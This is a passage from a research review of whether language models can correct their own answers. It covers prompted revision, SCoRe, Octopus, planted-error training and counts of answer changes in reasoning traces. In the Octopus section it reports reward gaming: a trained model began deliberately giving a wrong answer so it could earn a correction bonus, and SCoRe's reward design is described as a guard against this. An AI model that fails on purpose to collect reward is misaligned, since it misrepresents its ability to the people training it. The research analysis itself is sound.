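The team concludes that models mostly generate a new answer instead of correcting the old one. That fits the scores on the first two tests, since answering afresh leaves accuracy unchanged on average. When matching explanations, however, the models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. The team takes this as a sign that the models can detect errors, but it may not be. Models tend to be less consistent on questions they find hard, so answering again would also change wrong answers more often than right ones.

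The models' difficulty fixing wrong answers also helps explain why telling them which answers were wrong raised their accuracy so little. With that feedback, Llama-3.1-405B fixed 16.8% of its errors, although picking one of the other three options at random would have fixed 33.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 37.2% and DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3%. Some of these models did worse than chance at replacing an answer even with perfect feedback on whether it was wrong, although Kamoi and colleagues had identified feedback as the bottleneck.

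The prompt probably made the models look worse than they are. The model had to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which was presented as another annotator's, and explain its choice in only one or two sentences, which left little room to rework anything. When models were told to change a film rating only if they found a specific error, they revised much less often, and their losses shrank but did not disappear.

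In the human comparison, the team also did not have people answer again without seeing an earlier answer, so some of their improvement may have come from practice at the task, which a model with fixed weights does not get. The finding about models seems to extend to newer ones, at least with this prompt. When matching explanations, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

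### When checking is easier than answering

If poor judgement limits revision, revision should work better where answers are easy to judge. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* using satisfiability (SAT) puzzles. Such a puzzle lists conditions like "*x*₁ is true, or *x*₂ is false, or *x*₃ is true", and solving it means finding values that satisfy all of them. As with a sudoku, checking a proposed solution is far quicker than finding one.

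On 234 of these puzzles, all five models tested scored higher after one revision. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Haiku changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. Mistral did this most often, but with only about 6% of its right answers, and it fixed half of its wrong ones.

By contrast, Haiku's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5% after revision on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. But it changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and found a similar number of new right answers. Guessing twice would produce roughly the same pattern. In the word game Codenames, where no clue is simply right or wrong, Haiku replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

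Stav and colleagues also had two other language models rate how easy it was to check answers to 23 kinds of problem from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Problems rated easier to check tended to gain more from revision, with a correlation of 0.65 between the rating and the average gain. Scores on film recommendations, which are hard to check, fell by 4.3 points. But the largest gain, 16.2 points, came on logic-grid puzzles, which the raters scored at only 36 out of 100 for ease of checking and 97 for the amount of reasoning required. On those puzzles, the second pass may have helped just by letting the model reason for longer.

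The prompts make this hard to rule out. On many of the BIG-Bench problems, Stav and colleagues first told the model it was a "precise short-answer engine", then asked it for a critique and fresh reasoning in the later stages. On SAT, they explained how to check each condition in turn only in the revision prompt. Their revision prompts added no facts about the task, but this is still close to the imbalance that Huang and colleagues found in Self-Refine. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare revision with a longer first attempt that used the same amount of computation. The SAT gains are probably still real, because solving each puzzle again from scratch would be unlikely to leave so many right answers intact. But a model that checked each condition before giving its first answer might get much of the same benefit.

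Medical questions are harder to check, since judging a diagnosis takes much the same knowledge as making one. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o review its reasoning up to ten times, stopping once it found no errors. It accepted its first answer more than 85% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.8% on US licensing questions and fell from 70.8% to 69.0% on questions about research abstracts. On Spanish specialist exams it fell from 91.4% to 90.6%, a difference of two questions. Accuracy did not improve steadily with further rounds of review.

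### The same words in a new turn

In all of these experiments, the request to revise came in a separate message, whereas a reasoning model rechecks its work partway through its own text. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (October 2026) suggests that this difference matters. Jeon, Cho and colleagues collected traces in which Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, had failed problems from the 2026 AIME. They cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points and had the model continue 16 times from each cut.

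In some conditions, they inserted text at the cut for the model to continue from. They tried "Wait", "Hmm", an instruction to solve the problem a different way, and irrelevant words such as "turtle". All of these led to about as many right answers as inserting nothing. When they instead ended the model's turn at the cut and sent the same words as a new message from the user, the model reached the right answer substantially more often.

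Jeon and colleagues built a correction method on this result. They kept the reasoning model's weights unchanged and trained a very small separate network to choose where to cut a failed trace. At the cut, they added a new user message, "Resolve this concisely." Across four reasoning models and six mathematics tests, average accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 37.1% for plain repeated sampling. They also trained a version to choose the best place to insert the instruction into the model's own text, but it improved accuracy less with every model.

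Jeon and colleagues suggest that a model treats inserted words as part of its own reasoning and carries on, but treats a user's message as an instruction to change course. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because an empty user message also raised accuracy. The token limit probably matters a great deal. Each attempt could use at most 8,192 tokens, and Qwen3-4B's attempts at the 2024 AIME averaged about 7,700, so many must have reached the limit. Starting a new turn also closed the model's thinking section, which would make a model stuck rechecking its work more likely to write down an answer, whether or not it had found an error. When Jeon and colleagues tripled the limit, their method no longer beat repeated sampling on either Qwen3 model, though it kept a 7-point lead on a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

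Even so, adding "wait" to a trace is not equivalent to asking for a revision. When a reasoning model writes "wait" unprompted, something in the preceding text, possibly a sign of an error, has made the word likely. An experimenter can insert the word where nothing in the text made it likely.

The poor results of prompted revision are only weak evidence about o1. In these experiments, a message tells an unchanged model to review an answer it has already given, often a short one. In a trace like o1's, the model rechecks its work without being prompted and can start before it has settled on an answer, and training may have reinforced this habit.

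Asking a reasoning model to revise after it has finished does not close this gap. In Zhang's GSM8K runs, a version of Qwen 14B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fixed 48.1% of its errors and changed 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose by 6.5 points, while that of the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B fell by 1.4 points. Zhang did not use the same set-up for every model, and cautions that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasoning training. Another reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, hit its limit of 1,024 tokens in about half of its first traces, so some of its second attempts may only have completed unfinished work.

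## Training a model to revise its answer

A model that doesn't improve its answers when asked to revise might still learn to do so with practice. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind released SCoRe in September 2024, the same month as the o1 preview, and it is still the clearest example of training a model to correct itself. They measured the model's first and second attempts before and after training, and documented the methods that failed.

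As in the remainder problem, the model makes two attempts with a fixed instruction between them, and it never sees the checker's grades, even during training. The mathematics experiments tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models at the time, on 500 school contest problems from the MATH collection. Before training, a second attempt lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%.

### Why imitating corrections failed

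The simplest approach is supervised fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections. Kumar and colleagues tried two versions, both using the model's own outputs. For STaR, they had the model attempt many problems and revise its answers, then trained it on the cases where a wrong answer became right. They repeated this cycle three times. For Pair-SFT, they took a wrong and a right solution to the same problem and joined them, treating the right one as if it were a revision of the wrong one.

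After STaR training, the model scored 55.4% on its first attempt and 41.2% on its second. Every training example had started with a wrong answer, so the model never learned when to keep an answer, and it changed 35% of its right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples in which both attempts were right prevented most of these errors, but revision then raised the score by only 0.4 points. With Pair-SFT, revision raised it by 1.8 points. When right-to-right examples were added to the Pair-SFT data, revision gained nothing, because none of the 500 answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

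Kumar and colleagues blame behaviour collapse and distribution shift. In behaviour collapse, the model puts its effort into the first attempt and then makes trivial edits or none. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the mistakes in the training examples, which the model made before training, and the mistakes it makes afterwards. To show the mismatch, they tested the Pair-SFT model throughout training on two sets of first attempts. It got steadily better at correcting a fixed set from the original model but worse at correcting its own.

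The results were similar for programming. Pair-SFT raised a model's success rate at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the models revised their own programs, accuracy fell by 1.8 points with Pair-SFT and rose by 12.2 points with SCoRe.

### Why plain reinforcement learning stopped revising too

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model trains on responses it has just written (on-policy training). Kumar and colleagues first tried the obvious reward, given only for a correct second attempt. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon rarely changed its answer.

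The reward allowed this because it is the same whether a model corrects a wrong first answer or repeats a correct one. A model can get very good at answering the training problems on its first attempt, and learning to correct itself then earns little extra reward. Kumar and colleagues argue that only the correcting strategy carries over to new problems. That is a little strong, since better first attempts carry over too, but a model that has learned only to repeat itself can't recover from a wrong first answer.

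### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe makes the direct strategy less attractive. In Stage I, the model earns reward only for its second attempt, and a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the base model:

objective = *r*₂ − β₂ × (divergence of first attempts from the base model)

Here *r*₂ is 1 if the second attempt is right and 0 otherwise. The divergence measures how far training has moved the probabilities of the first attempt. On MATH, β₂ was 0.1, ten times the weight of the general penalty that the method uses to keep the model from changing too fast. Because the first attempts can hardly improve, the model has to write better second attempts to increase its reward.

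Stage II lifts this restriction and rewards both attempts. It also adds a bonus of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁) to the second attempt's reward, with α set to 10. Leaving out the general penalty, the rewards are:

| First attempt, then second | Reward for the first | Reward for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 0 | 11 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 1 | −10 |

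SCoRe credits each attempt only with its own reward, so a wrong first answer earns 0 whatever comes after it. Training therefore does not reinforce failing the first attempt on purpose to collect the large bonus for correcting it. In a side experiment, Kumar and colleagues let the first attempt share in later rewards, with α lowered to 1, and the model again stopped revising.

### Where the gain came from

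Kumar and colleagues report changed answers as shares of all 500 problems. The last two columns below convert these into fix and break rates.

| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right, of all problems | Right to wrong, of all problems | Fix rate, of wrong first answers | Break rate, of right first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
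| Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe fixes 14.5% of incorrect answers. It also reduces the share of correct answers that the model changes, from 30.0% to 2.3%. The paper's text gives this drop as 15.8% to 1.4% of correct answers, but those figures are shares of all problems.

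On mathematics, SCoRe mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone. The SCoRe-trained model's second attempts scored 23.0 points higher than the base model's. Of those points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, 7.4 from better first answers, and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. The trained model fixed 29 of its 200 wrong answers and the base model fixed 23 of its 237, a difference small enough to be chance.

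Even this benefit depends on a comparison that puts the base model at a disadvantage, because the revision instruction hints at an error. With Self-Refine's prompts, the base model lost only 1.0 point when it revised. It also doesn't have to be asked to revise at all. Compared with the base model's first attempt, SCoRe gains 11.8 points, 7.4 from better first answers and 4.4 from revision.

In programming, all of the gain from SCoRe came from revision. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short tasks, SCoRe slightly lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.0 Pro's first attempts, from 53.7% to 52.4%, but revising then added 12.2 points, up from 3.0. The model fixed 32% of its wrong programs, up from 17%, and broke 6% of its correct ones, down from 9%. So training can help a model fix wrong answers as well as leave correct ones alone. HumanEval tasks usually include a few sample inputs and outputs, which may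 make a faulty program easier to notice than a faulty proof.

On MATH, extra computation also raised accuracy more when some of it was used for revision. Taking the most common answer from 32 separate solutions per problem raised the accuracy of SCoRe's model by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions and revising each once raised it by 10.5 points. When the model revised repeatedly, for ten attempts in total, accuracy rose only slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off.

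### Training on single attempts

Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of SCoRe one at a time. Revision raised accuracy by 2.2 points without Stage I and by 2.6 without the bonus, compared with 4.4 for the full method. The most informative version for understanding o1 dropped the second attempt from training and rewarded the model for answering correctly in a single attempt. Its first attempts reached 61.8%, higher than SCoRe's 60.0%, but revision lowered its accuracy to 59.4%.

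The base model had lost 11.2 points by revising and the single-attempt model lost only 2.4, so training on single answers seems to have made revision less harmful, although the model never practised it. Revising still lowered the single-attempt model's score, which seems to count against the idea that rewarding right answers teaches a model to correct itself. Training on revisions can also improve first answers. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart and then to improve that code. The first stage trains only the revisions, but the first versions improved during that stage as well.

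The 2.4-point loss does not transfer directly to a reasoning model. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the model revised its answer in a second turn, which the single-attempt training neither included nor rewarded. In a trace like o1's, the model rechecks its work before giving a final answer, so the reward for that answer can reinforce the rechecking.

The explanation for behaviour collapse does carry over, because here too an outcome reward is the same whether the model corrects a mistake or derives the right answer the first time. If the base model never rechecked its work, there would be no corrections for the reward to reinforce. Kumar and colleagues noticed that SCoRe's model occasionally corrected itself within a single attempt, but they did not count how often.

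### Correction inside one response

The closest test of whether behaviour collapse happens within a single response uses a model that answers questions about images. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to write a full solution, a special marker and then another full solution in one response.

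They had first looked for corrections in the reasoning version of the same model. When they appended "Wait" to its answers, it changed a wrong answer to a right one on 0.3% of all problems and a right answer to a wrong one on 0.2%. The model had already finished reasoning, so these figures exclude any corrections it made earlier in the trace. But corrections were also rare during training. Even when a prompt encouraged the model to correct itself, fewer than 1% of the responses turned a wrong answer into a right one.

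Ding and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model the two-solution format, and rewarded it only for a correct final answer. Accuracy rose, but the solutions before and after the marker remained almost equally accurate throughout training. Behaviour collapse therefore also happened within a single response, at least in this rigid format.

Adding a bonus for corrections made things worse. The new reward gave 1.0 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.75 for being right both times, 0 for being wrong both times and −0.25 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. After about 200 training steps, the model began to reason correctly, deliberately give a wrong answer and then correct it after the marker. SCoRe's bonus was far larger but applied only to the second attempt, whereas this reward covered the whole response and so reinforced the deliberate mistake along with the correction.

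Ding and colleagues' solution, Octopus, creates the missing examples by splitting eight responses to a problem into halves and pairing every first half with every second half, which gives 64 combinations. It then adds a balanced selection of these to the training batch, favouring pairs in which a wrong solution precedes a right one. At first the model learns only from the second halves. Later it also learns from first halves, but only in pairs where both halves are right or both are wrong, so that training never rewards a wrong first answer for the correction that follows it.

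This did open a gap between the accuracy of the two halves. The model's average accuracy over seven tests rose from 62.2% to 71.7%. Removing the recombined examples lowered the result to 67.4%, and pairing halves at random gave 68.6%, so the choice of corrections mattered. But ordinary reinforcement learning with 16 responses per problem, and no special treatment of corrections, reached 70.7%, so most of the improvement on these tests didn't require teaching the model to correct itself. The second halves are also complete solutions that were written after a different first half, so the model may be learning to solve the problem again rather than to find the mistake.

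In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to alternate between solving and verifying within a single response. If the model judges its solution wrong, it must solve the problem again, and if it judges it right, it stops. They introduced this pattern with supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they used about 3,100 examples built from the model's own wrong attempts, with more failed attempts on harder problems. They did not train the model on the tokens of the wrong solutions, so that it would learn to respond to errors without learning to make them.

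When asked to verify an answer, existing models tended to solve the problem again and compare results. To avoid this, Ma and colleagues prompted for checks that did not re-solve the problem, and filtered out the invalid ones.

Reinforcement learning followed, using one of two rewards. The outcome reward depended only on the last solution. The process reward applied to every step, giving +1 for a correct solution or verification verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. The process version also compared each step only with steps that had the same history of successes and failures. For example, it compared a second solution written after a failed one with other second solutions written after failures, not with easy successes at the first attempt.

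The process reward improved the intermediate steps more, which Ma and colleagues think may help weaker models. The outcome reward gave stronger models more freedom and improved them more consistently. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 51.0% to 81.6%, but the same model reached 80.2% by imitating an equal number of long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger reasoning model. The final scores also don't show how much of the gain came from better checking and how much from the ordinary benefits of tuning a base model on mathematics.

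### Planted errors and borrowed corrections

If corrections are rare in a model's own output, a developer could generate them automatically. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) took correct worked solutions and replaced some steps with an error, followed by a fixed phrase admitting the mistake and then the correct step. As in S²R, they did not train the models to produce the errors. They used three small models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 sudoku.

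The planted errors closely resembled real ones. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues trained each model on clean solutions only and collected 100 of its errors. They then drew 10,000 errors from their generator at the same point in each solution. Between 95% and 99% of the real errors exactly matched a generated one.

The models learned to catch planted errors but often missed real ones. On sudoku, Qwen2.5 flagged 94% of planted errors but only 8% of the errors made by an otherwise identical model trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, Gemma 3 flagged 83% of planted errors and 20% of real ones. Qwen2.5 flagged more of the real multiplication errors, 78%, but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of planted ones. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it wrote the same wrong step again.

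Matching the errors was not enough, probably because the surrounding text matters too. A planted error usually appears where the model would have written something else, so the mismatch with the model's own prediction can reveal it. When the model makes a real error, the wrong number was its most likely prediction, so there is no mismatch. Sudoku moves are easy to check, so the difficulty of checking can't explain the failure either.

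The title slightly overstates the result, since the training raised sudoku accuracy by roughly 10 points for two of the three models. Multiplication accuracy rose by less than 5 points. The results are strong evidence against training on planted errors. Wu and colleagues conclude that they also help explain why on-policy reinforcement learning works so well, but the evidence for that is only suggestive because they trained no model that way for comparison.

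Reinforcement learning can also fail if a model starts with too little ability. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, studied models that reason much better in English than in Korean. They trained three models with GRPO on Korean mathematics. For each test, they then gave each model 100 problems it had originally failed, along with its wrong solutions. The models corrected their answers to between 2% and 29% of the problems.

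Kim and colleagues then added a stage before the reinforcement learning. They identified neurons that matter for processing Korean, and tuned about 100 of them in the early layers on worked corrections that began in English and ended in Korean. After the same reinforcement learning, the models corrected between 53% and 71% of their failures, except for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, which stayed at 4%. Kim and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B already solves most GSM8K problems and so has little to correct. That explanation seems weak, because the test included only problems the model had failed.

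They conclude that the tuning let the models use in Korean the reasoning they already had in English. The tuning data also contained examples of self-correction, so some of the jump may come from imitation. Imitation can't explain all of it, because other ways of training Llama-3.1-8B on the same data produced less correction after reinforcement learning. Overall accuracy changed much less than correction did. For Llama on Korean GSM8K, the share of failed problems it corrected rose from 4% to 60%, while the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning rose only from 1.1 to 4.3 points. The ability to fix a wrong solution on request evidently helps much less when the model isn't told which solutions are wrong.

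### Credit for part of a trace

GRPO gives every part of a trace the same credit, so when a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it, even the sound working is penalised. DASH, the method in *Know When to Stop*, splits a trace wherever the model states an answer and compares each answer with the correct one. The working that led to the right answer gets some credit, and the text that led away from it gets a penalty that grows with length. Each repeated confirmation of a right answer gets less credit than the last, so the model gains little by rechecking.

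On four sets of hard mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA averaged 55.7% before this training, 57.0% with GRPO, and 57.5% with GRPO and DASH together. With DR-GRPO, a variant that corrects GRPO's length bias, it averaged 58.1%, and adding DASH raised this to 59.5%. But the gains were uneven, and on the 2025 AIME, DASH lowered DR-GRPO's score from 50.3% to 47.5%.

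The model's behaviour also seems to have changed. In correct traces, the model trained with DASH noted a contradiction and then resolved it about twice as often as the one trained with GRPO (0.92 times per trace, compared with 0.47). The researchers found contradictions by searching for phrases such as "can't be right", so part of the increase could be a change in wording. Segment credit did not work by itself. DASH also gives partial reward to a trace that reached the right answer and then lost it, and without that partial reward the GRPO version averaged 54.6%, lower than the model had scored before training.

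*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) divides the work more finely, treating each step in a trace as an ordinary step, a statement that the previous step is wrong, or a corrected version of the wrong step. The method first trains the model to prefer correct steps, then to fix wrong ones, on the grounds that a model weak at single steps will make errors in both judging and fixing them, and that these errors will compound.

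### Using revisions to improve first answers

A model can also learn from revision without having to revise its answers after training. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) describes LEAF, a method that uses feedback only during training. The model tries a problem, sees its last answer along with a verdict or the results of failed tests, and tries again. About every fifth attempt, it starts afresh so that it doesn't stay stuck on one approach.

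After this exploration, one copy of the model serves as the teacher and another as the student. The teacher gets the problem together with an earlier attempt and feedback that had led to a right answer. The student gets only the problem and writes a response. Training then moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's at each point in that response.

Across tests of programming, mathematics and science, LEAF raised Qwen3-8B from 59.4% to 64.7% and Olmo-3-7B from 59.9% to 63.0%. GRPO raised them to 63.1% and 60.4% respectively. Training the models to imitate rewritten versions of the successful answers lowered both to 58.2%, another case of supervised fine-tuning failing on text that the student would not have written itself. LEAF made responses 60% longer on average, but we can't tell from accuracy whether the extra text contains checking or just fuller working.

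Chen and colleagues also reran SCoRe on these models, with little effect. Qwen3-8B reached 60.7% and Olmo-3-7B fell to 59.3%. The rerun did not closely replicate the original training. For mathematics, it allowed only 20 graded answers for each of 500 problems, whereas the original ran for 3,000 steps in batches of 512. The results suggest that SCoRe needs a longer run, or that newer models have less to gain from it.

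Their most useful result for reasoning traces comes from a side experiment that involved no training. They gave Qwen3-8B MATH-500 problems it had already got wrong and told it that its previous answer was incorrect. When it could see that answer, it got 30.9% of the problems right and repeated the same wrong answer on 51.6%. When the answer was hidden, it got 53.0% right and repeated itself on 12.4%. Olmo-3-7B showed the same pattern, getting 44.0% right when it saw its old answer and 53.8% when it didn't.

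A wrong candidate answer in a reasoning trace normally stays in the model's context, so a reasoning model has to overcome that answer's influence each time it corrects itself. But seeing a wrong answer doesn't always hurt. On two programming benchmarks, seeing the failed program made no clear difference to Qwen3-8B and helped Olmo-3-7B, perhaps because a program that fails one test may need only a small edit.

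## How often reasoning models change their answer

Researchers have found that reflection in open models, including one from OpenAI, rarely replaces a wrong candidate answer with the right one. But they started counting these corrections late in the trace, and simple comparisons of traces with and without a revision can be misleading.

### Candidate answers in 27,000 traces

*First Try Matters*, a paper from MiroMind AI and two Singaporean universities, gives the most thorough count of how often reasoning models change their answer. The team collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open models, which ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion weights. Four of the models were trained with reinforcement learning, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and an updated version of R1, and the other four learned mainly by imitating a stronger model's traces. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an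 easier contest called the AMC, and two larger collections, OlympiadBench and MATH500. Because each AIME has only 30 problems, the team collected 32 traces per AIME problem from each model.

Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read every trace line by line and listed each line that gave an answer to the problem, or a value one trivial step away from it. A separate program then marked these candidate answers right or wrong. The team counted the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. On the remainder problem, a trace that states 1, rechecks the division and then states 3 has two candidates and one reflection, which corrects the answer.

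More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The team reports that reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Their detailed averages give slightly different ranges. These averages can also be used to calculate how many wrong first answers reflection corrected, minus the right ones it made wrong.

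| Model | First candidate right | Final answer right | Net share of first errors removed | Tokens after first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 30% |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 29% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 21% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 20% |
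| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 17% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 15% |

The 90% figure is weak evidence on its own. The extracting model was instructed to list every restatement, so "it leaves 3" followed by "thus the answer is 3" counts as a confirming reflection. Also, a model whose first candidate answer is right on 80% of problems has nothing to correct in most of its traces. The share of errors removed is a fairer measure, but it is still low. It is about 15% for gpt-oss-20b, which is probably the closest of the eight models to o1.

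Even this gain may come partly from misread answers. If the extracting model misreads a correct first answer but reads the final one properly, the trace looks like a correction. Human checkers judged that 94% of 426 candidates were extracted correctly, but they did not look for candidates the model had missed. Averaged over the eight models, reflection added about 6 points on OlympiadBench and 4 on MATH500, where answers can be fractions or formulas. It added 2 points on the 2025 AIME and less than 1 on the 2024 AIME, where every answer is a whole number.

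A test that cut reflection short partly supports this suspicion. The team trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate and make it answer. On OlympiadBench the model then scored 76.9%, higher than the 72.7% for first candidates in the extracting model's list. The detector may instead have missed some first candidates and stopped at later ones. It also seems to have stopped too early at times, since the model scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, below the 81.7% for first candidates. Over all five sets, stopping the model this way reduced token use by 29.9% and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points attributed to reflection in the count for this model.

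The team also found that models tend to produce more candidates on easier problems. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 on MATH500 and 3.7 on the 2025 AIME. The team takes this as a sign that models reflect most on the problems that least require it. However, reflection used more tokens on the harder problems, with 3,705 per AIME problem and 2,345 per MATH500 problem.

### Learning from reflection without using it

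A model might benefit from training on traces that contain reflection, yet gain little from the reflection it writes itself. The same team used supervised fine-tuning to separate these effects. They took traces from R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times, and made six versions of each, cut at the first through sixth candidate answers. They then closed the thinking section and had the original model write its final answer. The six resulting training sets covered the same problems but contained different amounts of reflection.

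Longer traces contain more text to learn from, so the team trimmed every set to 28 million tokens. As a result, the set cut at the first candidate answer covered 6,754 problems, while the set cut at the sixth covered 3,405. The team trained Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set.

With Qwen3-8B's traces, models trained on the sixth-candidate set scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the first-candidate set, despite having seen half as many problems. Their first candidate answers accounted for 3.75 points of that advantage, and later reflection added only 0.3. They wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace, while the text before the first candidate stayed about the same length. So training on reflection improved the derivation of the first answer, and most of the extra reflection at test time was wasted. The result was less clear-cut with R1's traces, where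 reflection contributed 1.15 of a 3.8-point advantage.

The team suggests that reflections expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem. This is plausible, but they did not test it. One test would be to replace the reflections with separate solutions.

Because the cut traces ended in right answers, most of their reflections confirmed an answer. Such reflections would teach a model little about correcting one, so the team ran another experiment with about 6,000 problems, each with one trace that contained a correction and one that contained only confirmations. They varied the share of problems for which the training data used the correcting trace from none to all, but this made no consistent difference to accuracy. After a wrong candidate answer, the chance that the next one was right stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen. Imitating corrections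 failed, as it had in Kumar and colleagues' two-attempt experiments.

Reinforcement learning also mainly improved first candidates. The team compared two MiroMind models before and after reinforcement learning. First-candidate accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one, while the contribution of reflection rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points. Both models had already learned by imitation to write long traces before this training, so the comparison can't show how a model learns to reflect.

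### Changes of course in a million traces

A model can also change course before it states any answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such shifts because DeepSeek had described an "aha moment" in R1's training. They counted a shift only when the model gave an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and then rejected an earlier idea, chose another candidate, changed its method or resolved a contradiction. A program searched for the cues, and GPT-4o judged whether a material revision followed. They counted doubtful cases as no shift. On 20 traces, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human judges 90% of the time, but pairs of humans agreed only 70% of the time.

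They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free a car. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics. Every 50 training steps, they collected eight traces per problem at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is), for more than a million traces in total.

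Shifts occurred in 6.3% of the traces. In the smallest model, 2.57% of traces with a shift were correct, compared with 16.44% of those without one. Rush Hour puzzles distort this comparison because the model solved almost none of them but shifted in 14.3% of its attempts, and those attempts made up about 83% of its shifted traces. Without Rush Hour, accuracy works out to about 15% with a shift and 28% without one. The gap in percentage points barely changes, but shifted traces are then correct about half as often as the others, rather than a sixth as often.

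Difficulty also distorts the comparison, because hard problems make both shifts and wrong answers more likely. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro therefore also compared traces on the same problem.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Raw difference in accuracy | Difference within the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | +10.5 points | +3.3 points (could be chance) |
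| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | −18.4 points | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | −37.9 points | −8.3 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | −17.6 points | −5.3 points |

In mathematics, more than half of the raw difference disappears for each model, and more than three-quarters for Qwen2.5-7B. The remaining figures are also uncertain. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro analysed the smallest model's mathematics traces separately at each of four temperatures, they found a difference of 6.2 points at the highest temperature but only 0.3 to 1.1 points at the other three. Those estimates are hard to reconcile with the overall difference of 8.3 points.

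Even if shifted traces were reliably less accurate than other traces on the same problem, that would not show that shifting lowers accuracy. Suppose a model produces 100 traces on one problem, with 60 on track to a right answer and 40 on track to a wrong one. In 10 of those 40, the model detects trouble and changes its method, and 4 of the 10 reach the right answer. Shifted traces are then right 40% of the time and the others 67% of the time, even though shifting raised overall accuracy from 60% to 64%. A fair test would compare each shifted trace with what the model would have written from the same point without the shift.

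The trained models also have little in common with o1. Training raised mathematics scores from 31.0% to 35.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 61.6% to 66.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 40.2% to 48.4% for Llama. Responses to mathematics problems had a limit of 750 tokens, whereas the updated R1 averaged about 10,000 tokens per problem in *First Try Matters*. Shifts did not become helpful as training went on, but the training and the traces were both so short that the models had little chance to learn to use them.

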